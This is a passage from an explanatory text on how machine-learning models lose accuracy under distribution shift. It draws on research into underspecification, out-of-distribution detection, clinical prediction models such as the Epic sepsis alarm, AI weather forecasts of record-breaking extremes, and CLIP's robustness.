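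Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that one can replace another, so each score used a different selection of variants. The scores did about equally well on people in the mainly British training population. Their performance varied far more on people outside that population, and the rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

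### When accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy elsewhere

Those experiments compare models that are almost equally accurate on familiar data. When models differ widely in accuracy, those that are more accurate on familiar data often do better on shifted data too. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. Once they rescaled both axes, the points lay close to a straight line for many shifts. The line explained 99.6% of the variation on a re-collected version of ImageNet and 98.4% on satellite pictures from later years. Training for longer, adding data from the same source or changing the settings moved a model along the line but seldom off it.

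This pattern is known as accuracy on the line. Models usually still lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, but by an amount that the line predicts. Researchers call any accuracy above that prediction effective robustness.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the points fall on a line. Each case is a long list of numbers, scattered around one centre for the first class and the opposite centre for the second. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the scatter by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For any linear rule learned from the original data,

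Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift),

where Φ⁻¹, the rescaling used in the plots, converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 90% accuracy drops to about 82%, one with 95% to 88%, and one with 99% to 95%. The random movement hardly matters, because in a space with very many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the model uses.

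The theory assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. This assumption fails when a shortcut reverses, because the models rely on the feature that changed. The best-known exception in the study is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue pictures in which models must find tumours, with test pictures from a hospital that supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that scored 95% on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Training on artificially varied pictures narrowed this range but did not eliminate it.

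Models that do better on familiar data can even do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports this pattern in an experiment with digits whose colour partly predicts the label, when some of the training labels were wrong. The usual positive relation returned when the researchers removed the wrong labels or stopped training before the networks had memorised them.

### What an average over the new data can hide

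A model can be more accurate than another on average in new conditions and still do worse for some patients. Suppose two models are tested at a new hospital on 700 ordinary patients and 300 with an unusual condition. Model A gets 560 of the ordinary patients and 210 of the others right, a total of 770. Model B, which did better in training, gets 644 and 180 right, a total of 824. Plotting overall accuracy at the new hospital against accuracy in training would give a rising line. Such a line is often taken as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, but it doesn't show that Model B is worse for the 300 patients with the unusual condition.

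Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in standard test collections. They trained several hundred to several thousand models for each collection and recorded which shifted cases each model got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of cases on which the models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. They checked each subset with models not used in the search, and counted the relation as reversed if the correlation between the two accuracies was −0.3 or lower.

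| Task | Source of the shifted cases | Shifted cases | Largest subset with a reversed relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality in a chest X-ray | Another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | Other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour in a tissue picture | Another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Five kinds of object | Another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
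| Wild animals | Another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Seven kinds of object | Sketches instead of photos and paintings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the shifted cases and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000.

The algorithm chose the cases to produce this reversal, so it might find such a subset in any data, but two comparisons are evidence against that. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive relation, and subsets of the cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models used for the search and for the check had entirely different designs.

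The correlations also show the direction of the relation but not its size, so the better models may have been only slightly worse on these cases. The affected patients are hard to identify too. One category of disease of the lining around the lungs was only slightly more common in an X-ray subset than in the full set (68% compared with 61%). In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, warns that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations support only the weaker claim that better models tended to do worse on those cases. The wording of the abstract in the conference proceedings is also cautious, stating that the rising line "can be an artifact" of averaging.

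Both findings can be true because the more accurate model is usually a good choice for the average new case but can be a bad one for a large group of new cases. External validations in hospitals can also miss this if they report only an average.

### How a model's confidence score works

A model with hidden weaknesses might still be safe to use if its output showed which cases it was likely to get wrong. A person could then handle those. Most classifiers already produce a number that looks suitable, and systems typically use it as follows:

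1. The network calculates a score z for each class, called a logit.
2. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^z over all the classes.
3. The highest of these probabilities is the model's confidence.
4. Engineers choose a threshold using familiar data, often so that 95% of familiar cases score above it.
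5. In use, the system gives an answer when the confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise it abstains and passes the case to a person.

Out-of-distribution detection follows the same steps but aims to decide whether a case comes from a different distribution. Some methods use the softmax confidence. Others use the network's features, the numbers it calculates just before the logits, and measure how far a new case's features are from those typical of each class.

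Confidence measures how clearly a case falls on one side of the model's dividing line, so it can be high even for a case unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a hospital fits a logistic regression to blood test values between 5 and 15, and the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5(x − 10))) for a value of x. At x = 15, the highest value in the records, the risk is 92%. If the laboratory changes its units and a healthy patient's result arrives as 30, the predicted risk is 99.995%, so the model is more confident about this patient than about anyone in the records.

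Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that this problem has no simple fix. A network trained to tell cats from dogs has learned only the features that separate the two. It may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane happens to have one of those features. Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity, because the network may be unsure about a familiar picture that contains several objects and has more than one correct label.

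Researchers tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Feature distance had a similar weakness. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use its features to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The method ranked a randomly chosen dog picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar picture 53.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.537), compared with 50% for guessing. The network had never needed the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so it hadn't learned them.

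### Proposed fixes and their limits

A common remedy is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a warning that a case is unfamiliar. This has some support, since the ResNet-50 copies in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment disagreed on 25% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but on 51% of pictures showing the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. Li and colleagues object that the models disagree about which label is right, not about whether the case is familiar. With more familiar data, the models become more alike, so the warning gets weaker even though unfamiliar cases are just as common.

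Models can also agree because they share a shortcut. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a method that uses agreement between models to estimate their accuracy on new data without using the right answers. The estimates were almost perfect when the data contained no misleading correlation, but when there was one, the models agreed more often than they were right, so the method overestimated their accuracy.

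Other remedies include unfamiliar examples in the model's training. Li and colleagues found that training a network to be uncertain about a varied set of unfamiliar pictures improved detection in most of their tests, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects, which the network should still have recognised. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar pictures the network met later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Larger networks with more training data did better, but even the largest network's features could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures.

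Another way to detect unfamiliar cases is to model the familiar data directly and flag any case to which the model assigns a low probability. But how likely a case is to come from a different distribution also depends on what that distribution looks like, so its probability under the familiar one isn't enough. Li and colleagues found that models that described the familiar data better were sometimes worse at detecting unfamiliar data.

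Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not solve the whole problem, because its alarm is useful only if unfamiliar cases are also the ones the model gets wrong. No method that examines the inputs alone can detect a concept shift, such as the one that occurs when the hospital starts treating every patient with a high test result. And a hospital that buys a new scanner would rather have a model that still works than one that rejects every picture.

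### Early warnings in robots and during training

Researchers can test this on robots, because a failed task is easy to recognise. Some robots plan with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The robot can compare the prediction with what it then sees, so a large prediction error might be a warning sign.

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) compared prediction errors with success on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent has to push a block into position. They ran 256 attempts at each of four levels of unfamiliarity, from the training examples to random movements with changed colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction errors grew as the conditions became less familiar. Within each level, however, successful and failed attempts had largely the same range of errors, so the size of the error gave little indication of which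 attempts would fail. This held for both world models they examined.

Failures were common after small visual changes. One of the models, LeWM, succeeded in 50.8% of attempts with no changes, but in only 6% when the background colour changed and 12% when the block's shape changed. Maes and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar input, rather than the amount of prediction error, is the main cause of the failures.

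*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tests whether a network's internal activity can warn of failure. OpenVLA turns camera pictures and written instructions directly into robot movements. In a simulator, it completed 57 of 100 tasks normally and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the picture. Mahato and Ren recorded the network's internal activity at each step and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Among the failed attempts with the black rectangle, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.972, where 0.5 is chance. A rival method, which altered the picture slightly and checked whether the robot's movements changed, scored 0.496.

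The probe worked much less well as an alarm. When the researchers shifted the camera picture instead of covering part of it, the AUROC dropped to 0.689. Even with a threshold set on undisturbed attempts, the probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed attempt. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot often failed without any disturbance. But an attempt has many steps, so even a low rate of false alarms per step means frequent interruptions. The high score is also hard to interpret, because the probe's training and test attempts began from the same positions. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that failures leave a recognisable trace, not that the probe could predict new ones.

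Conformal prediction sets thresholds with a mathematical guarantee about how often the system will be wrong. The guarantee requires new cases to be statistically interchangeable with those used to set the threshold. Held-out tests depend on the same condition, which a changed environment can break.

A warning might also come earlier, while the model is still learning. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks to classify digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, with a coloured pixel in the corner that always indicated the correct answer. In many runs, accuracy on digits with and without the pixel rose together before a lasting gap opened. Monin trained a simple predictor to tell whether this gap would appear within the next 200 training steps. It used only measurements from ordinary training, such as the network's confidence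 and the size of its weight changes.

The predictor was right 71% to 74% of the time on new runs, compared with 50% for guessing. It needed recent history to avoid false warnings. In runs where no gap appeared, a version that used only the current measurements gave a false warning 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 3% for one that also used averages and trends over the previous 100 steps. On a different type of network, the full predictor was right only 58% of the time, although a version based only on confidence and related measurements lost less accuracy.

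To train the predictor, Monin had to identify when each gap had opened, which required digits without the pixel. To do the same for a risk score, a hospital would already have to know the shortcut and have data in which it no longer worked.

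## How badly do models fail in real use?

A hospital can test how well a risk score works on its own patients by comparing their scores with what happens to them. Several American hospitals have done this with a commercial alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

Most such studies report accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of sick patients the model flags (its sensitivity) against the share of healthy patients it flags by mistake, as researchers lower the alarm threshold. As in the tests on unfamiliar pictures, the area equals the chance that the model ranks a random pair correctly, here one sick patient and one healthy one, with ties counted as half.

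In the invented hospital, 80% of the patients who deteriorated had a high blood test result, against 10% of the others. If we pick one patient at random from each group, the test ranks them correctly 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and ties 26% of the time. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. The label shift leaves the AUROC at 0.85, although the true risk after a high result falls from 67% to 30%. The covariate shift lowers it to 0.80, although the original rule is still the best one available. AUROC therefore measures only how well a model ranks patients. It does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the true ones.

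### The Epic sepsis alarm

Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the first version of its sepsis model, a logistic regression that recalculates each patient's risk several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on their own patients and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

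Their data covered 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the alarm threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. It also added little to what doctors already knew, because they had failed to give timely antibiotics to only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged.

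Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figure comes from Epic and the Michigan researchers defining sepsis differently. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. They also disagreed with Epic about when sepsis begins. Changing the definition of the outcome is a form of concept shift, and it would have lowered the score even in the hospitals where Epic developed the model.

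The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the prescription predicts sepsis well in past records but comes too late to be useful as a warning. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that found the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before their treatment began. A test that also counts predictions made after treatment starts will give the model credit for detecting the doctor's suspicion.

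Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

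Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one formula, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records before using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found. For predictions made before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90.

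All four health systems had adjusted the model first, so the study cannot show how well it would have worked without local data. Even after adjustment, the same score meant different things in different health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more patients than it expected, even if the model had an excellent AUROC.

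Most alerts were still false. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model is also unreliable in the first hour unless blood count results are available, which is a problem for patients who fall ill quickly. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before the model could give a usable score, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The headline figures therefore leave out many of the patients for whom an early warning would have had the least time to work.

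### A maternal-risk model in Nigeria

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a smaller 2026 study in which ranking suffered much less than calibration. The researchers trained a model on Asian datasets to identify high-risk pregnancies from measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose, then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. AUROC, a measure of ranking, fell from 0.964 to 0.865, which many hospitals would still consider good. But the average gap between the predicted risks and the actual frequencies rose from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points.

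The errors were concentrated among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. In this group, AUROC was 0.581, and the model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the women who were not at high risk. The group was small, and the uncertainty range for its AUROC (0.430 to 0.732) includes both guessing and moderate accuracy. Training data also made a large difference. In Nigeria, models trained on one public collection scored 0.920, while those trained on another scored 0.816.

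### Schizophrenia treatment across trials

In *Why Validation Matters* (2018), Chekroud described a test of whether a model could predict which patients antipsychotic drugs would help, using data on 1,511 patients from five trials. The model was given 125 facts about each patient from before treatment, including symptom ratings and blood tests. It had to predict whether the patient's symptom score would fall by at least 25% within four weeks.

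Chekroud and colleagues published the full study, *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, in *Science* in 2024. The models predicted outcomes well in the trial they were trained on, but no better than chance in the other trials. Training on several trials together didn't improve predictions for the one left out. Although all the patients had schizophrenia and took similar drugs, the trials differed in whom they recruited and how they were run. If those differences changed how a patient's characteristics relate to the outcome, this was a concept shift.

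*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler explanation, that the models had too many inputs for the number of patients. The five trials had 1,511 patients in total, an average of about 300 per trial, or fewer than three patients per input. If so, overfitting rather than a distribution shift caused the failure, and the remedy would be fewer inputs or more patients.

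There is some evidence that such predictions can carry over. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* trained models separately on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people in their first episode of psychosis, then tested each group's models on the other group. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for patients who reached remission and for those who did not, so guessing scores 50%. The models' balanced accuracy was 62% to 69% within each group and 64% to 66% in the other group. They still worked with only eight or nine inputs, which fits Hieronymus and colleagues' explanation. However, two groups are too few to show that differences between trials don't matter, and 65% is a modest result.

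### Removing strong storms from the training data

When a medical model loses accuracy at a new hospital, the cause is hard to identify because the new hospital differs from the old one in many ways at once. Weather researchers can run something closer to a controlled experiment. Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which use equations of motion to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models are instead trained on decades of reconstructed past weather, usually a dataset called ERA5, to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours. They repeat that step to forecast days ahead.

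Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model could forecast a storm stronger than any it had been trained on. They trained three versions of the model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, five times each from different random starting weights. The first version used all the data. For the second, they removed every sample with tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this roughly meant removing all cyclones of Category 3 or above. It also removed a quarter of the data, so for the third version they removed a quarter at random but kept all the strong cyclones.

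They tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The full version and the one with random removals both forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The version trained without strong cyclones could barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals, whereas the real storms fell below 970. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

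The same physics governed all these storms, so the relation between the present state of the atmosphere and the next one had not changed. This was a covariate shift into a region with no training cases. Ordinary tests did not reveal it, because all three versions were about equally accurate for global weather and for weaker cyclones. The version trained without strong cyclones also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version, since a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

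Some of what the model learned about strong cyclones in one region did transfer to another. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, one without strong cyclones from the western Pacific and one without those from the North Atlantic. Both predicted that Category 5 storms would strengthen in the region whose strong cyclones had been removed, often to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as the full version.

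The transfer depended on the storms working in the same way. The training data for the version without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help. Heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while storms at higher latitudes get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two types. The training data therefore included similarly low pressures, but not in combination with the other conditions found in strong tropical cyclones.

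In 2024, Dubai had roughly twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data, yet two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that researchers attribute this success to similar events elsewhere in the training data. An event that breaks a local record may therefore still be familiar to a model trained on data from the whole world.

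### Do AI models fail on record-breaking weather?

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in real forecasts. They found every place on land where the temperature or wind in 2020 broke the local 1979–2017 record for that month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with neighbouring places in the same heatwave counted separately. They compared three leading AI models with HRES, a high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

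Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES, a physics-based weather model, across all weather, but HRES was better at forecasting record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

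Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion because of what the AI models were trained to do. A model that minimises the average squared error learns to forecast the average of all the outcomes that could follow from today's weather. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C, and the record is 41 °C. The best forecast by squared error is the average, 40 °C. On record-breaking days, this forecast is 2 degrees too low if the temperature reaches 42 °C and 4 degrees too low if it reaches 44 °C. The model never forecasts a record, and its error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though it forecasts the average perfectly. HRES is a single simulation of what might happen, so it does not pull extremes towards the average in this way.

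Zhang and colleagues had already addressed part of this problem by repeating the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the actual weather, exceeded the record. HRES still did better, but choosing cases this way doesn't change what the AI models were trained to predict. A fairer comparison uses ensembles (sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes) from both kinds of model.

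*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and physics-based forecasts of heat in 2022. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

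The physics-based ensemble performed poorly in large part because its forecasts were too similar to one another. A standard statistical correction reduced its share of completely missed records to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for the AI model, WeatherNext 2. The correction improved the ensemble's Brier score by only 14%, and WeatherNext 2 still scored better on that measure.

One weakness of this test is that it defines records by the years up to 2017. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note that the archived WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 came from a version trained on data up to 2021, which may include some temperatures above those older records. They instead used records up to 2021 and measured the margin by which each new record exceeded the old one, relative to how much the local extremes usually vary from year to year. Four AI ensembles outperformed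 the physics-based one for heat and cold at almost every margin. Their lead shrank at larger margins for wind but grew for heat, partly because the physics-based ensemble forecast very large heat records too often.

The choice of reference data can also change the result. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020 and found that the ranking of the models could reverse depending on which reconstruction of the actual weather they treated as correct. This may help explain why Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the largest ones.

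Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 journal studies and concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage for record-breaking weather. But almost all the evaluations of records in their review used AI models trained on squared error. The newer results show that AI ensembles can forecast heat well beyond local records, so Zhang and colleagues' findings don't show that AI models in general are unable to extrapolate.

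The objection has less force against Sun and colleagues' experiment. Their versions of FourCastNet all had the same training objective, and only the one trained without strong cyclones failed so badly, so the missing storms must be the cause. Newer models still have trouble with storm strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN underestimated their strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer.

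### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where the company Waymo runs driverless taxis. Some taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo said later that month that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm what it should do. So many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

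This was a covariate shift, because dark traffic lights became common but the right way to drive past one stayed the same. The driving software mostly handled the dark lights. The system for passing uncertain cases to people failed, because it depended on such cases being rare and not all arriving together. A hospital that sends its model's least confident predictions to a doctor relies on the same assumption, and a new scanner or an epidemic could make that assumption false.

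Waymo's account gives no accuracy figures for normal conditions, so it doesn't show how much worse the cars drove. The company also had an interest in stressing the lights its cars passed successfully. It responded by sending the cars information about power cuts, so that they would request confirmation less often. In effect, this adds part of the context as an input.

### How large is the typical loss?

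Cases like these attract attention because something went wrong. Google Flu Trends, for example, became famous for overestimating flu. Researchers have to pool results from many models, including those that worked, to find how much performance models usually lose in real use.

*AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 39 studies with 11,558 patients. The models used brain scans to distinguish glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, from cancer that has spread there. At hospitals that had supplied no training data, sensitivity was about 5 percentage points lower and specificity (the share of negative cases the model gets right) about 2 points lower. The table shows these results alongside the clinical cases above.

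| Model | Measure | Original or internal test | External validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, first version, Michigan | AUROC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| Epic sepsis model, second version, adjusted locally | AUROC | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Maternal risk, Nigeria | AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Schizophrenia remission, two patient groups | Balanced accuracy | 62–69% | 64–66% |
| Type of brain tumour, pooled studies | Sensitivity | 88.9% | 83.8% |
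| Type of brain tumour, pooled studies | Specificity | 83.0% | 80.7% |

The accuracy losses in the best-known clinical failures are therefore probably much larger than usual. In the pooled studies, accuracy fell by a few points, and the second Epic model and the schizophrenia models lost little or none. AI weather models also do very well outside the rare conditions that cause them trouble. Messori and colleagues note that GraphCast, one of the models that did badly on record-breaking weather, beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 standard measures of forecast accuracy.

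The drop in sensitivity from 88.9% to 83.8% means that the models missed about 16 positive cases in 100 instead of 11, an increase of nearly half. However, this is one review of one diagnosis, so it can't establish how much performance other kinds of model typically lose. The pooled internal and external figures may also come from partly different sets of studies, and the external figures exclude models that nobody tested at another hospital.

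An average is also of limited use to someone deciding whether to install a particular model. Wong and colleagues ran the first Epic model silently alongside the second at their four health systems. The first model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four, even though the researchers defined sepsis the same way at each.

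## Does more varied training data remove the weakness?

The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them, but versions trained on strong cyclones in one ocean did much better at forecasting those in another. This suggests that the weakness comes from gaps in the training data. Few conditions would be unfamiliar to a model trained on enough places, times and circumstances.

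More varied training data also weakens shortcuts. In Li's two-input example, a model trained only where the bed's position has a strength of 0.80 relies on that position. Adding an equal number of records from a hospital where that strength is −0.30 lowers the average to 0.25, below the blood test's 0.55, so the blood test becomes the better predictor even in the training data. Nobody has to know which input is the shortcut, as long as the records include enough places where it fails.

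The best evidence for this argument comes from image recognition, where researchers can compare models trained on one carefully assembled collection with models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web.

### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so a high score there doesn't show that a model copes unusually well with change. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measured how far a model exceeds expectations. They fitted a curve, β, that predicts a standard model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data. The effective robustness of a model f is then

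acc_D′(f) − β(acc_D(f)),

where acc_D(f) is again its accuracy on familiar data and acc_D′(f) its accuracy on shifted data.

Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the test pictures, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 69%, its effective robustness is the 6-point difference. A model that scores 81% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has lost the usual 12 points, so its effective robustness is zero.

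A model can have high effective robustness and still be of little use, for example if it scores 40% on both collections. Taori and colleagues therefore separately measured whether a technique raises accuracy on the shifted data, which they call relative robustness. Few of their models improved on both measures, and none did so by much.

### How CLIP broke the pattern

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model called CLIP to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the best match. It can therefore attempt a new classification task without training examples for that task, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

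The researchers tested CLIP on seven image collections that differ from ImageNet in natural ways, including sketches, video frames and objects seen from odd angles. ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet, made five times as many mistakes on these collections as on ImageNet's own test pictures. CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these collections by up to 75%.

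Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier to its features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted collections fell slightly. Among the seven, accuracy improved most clearly on ImageNetV2, whose makers had closely followed ImageNet's procedure. A hospital that adapts a broadly trained model to its own records may face the same trade-off.

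CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, the kind of pictures it contained, the use of captions in training, the wording of the captions used in testing, and the method of learning from matching pairs.

To isolate the effect of captions, researchers found the original text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. A CLIP model trained on those pictures and captions was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures with labels. CLIP does gain effective robustness when trained on a different set of about 15 million Flickr pictures with their text. The researchers trained another network on the pictures alone, then taught it ImageNet's labels using 1.7 million pictures whose text named exactly one class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet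 and an average of 18.8% on shifted collections, close to CLIP's 37.9% and 19.9%.

The evidence did not support the other explanations either. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Some caption wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect. Networks that learned from matching pairs of ImageNet pictures gained little or no effective robustness.

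Fang and colleagues concluded that the greater diversity of the training pictures was the main cause. Their experiments show only that the source of the pictures matters, not which property of the source is responsible.

### Had CLIP already seen the test conditions?

Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, doubted that they had solved the problem. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, CLIP scored 88%, worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. They found almost no similar pictures in CLIP's training data. They concluded that their approach works around brittleness by relying on the training data to cover everything, which they called "a naive assumption".

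Near-copies of test pictures in the training data explain little of CLIP's success. Radford and colleagues checked 35 test collections and found that a median of 2.2% of a collection's pictures had a near-copy in the training data. These near-copies rarely changed a collection's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. However, a test picture can be familiar even if the training data contains no near-copy of it.

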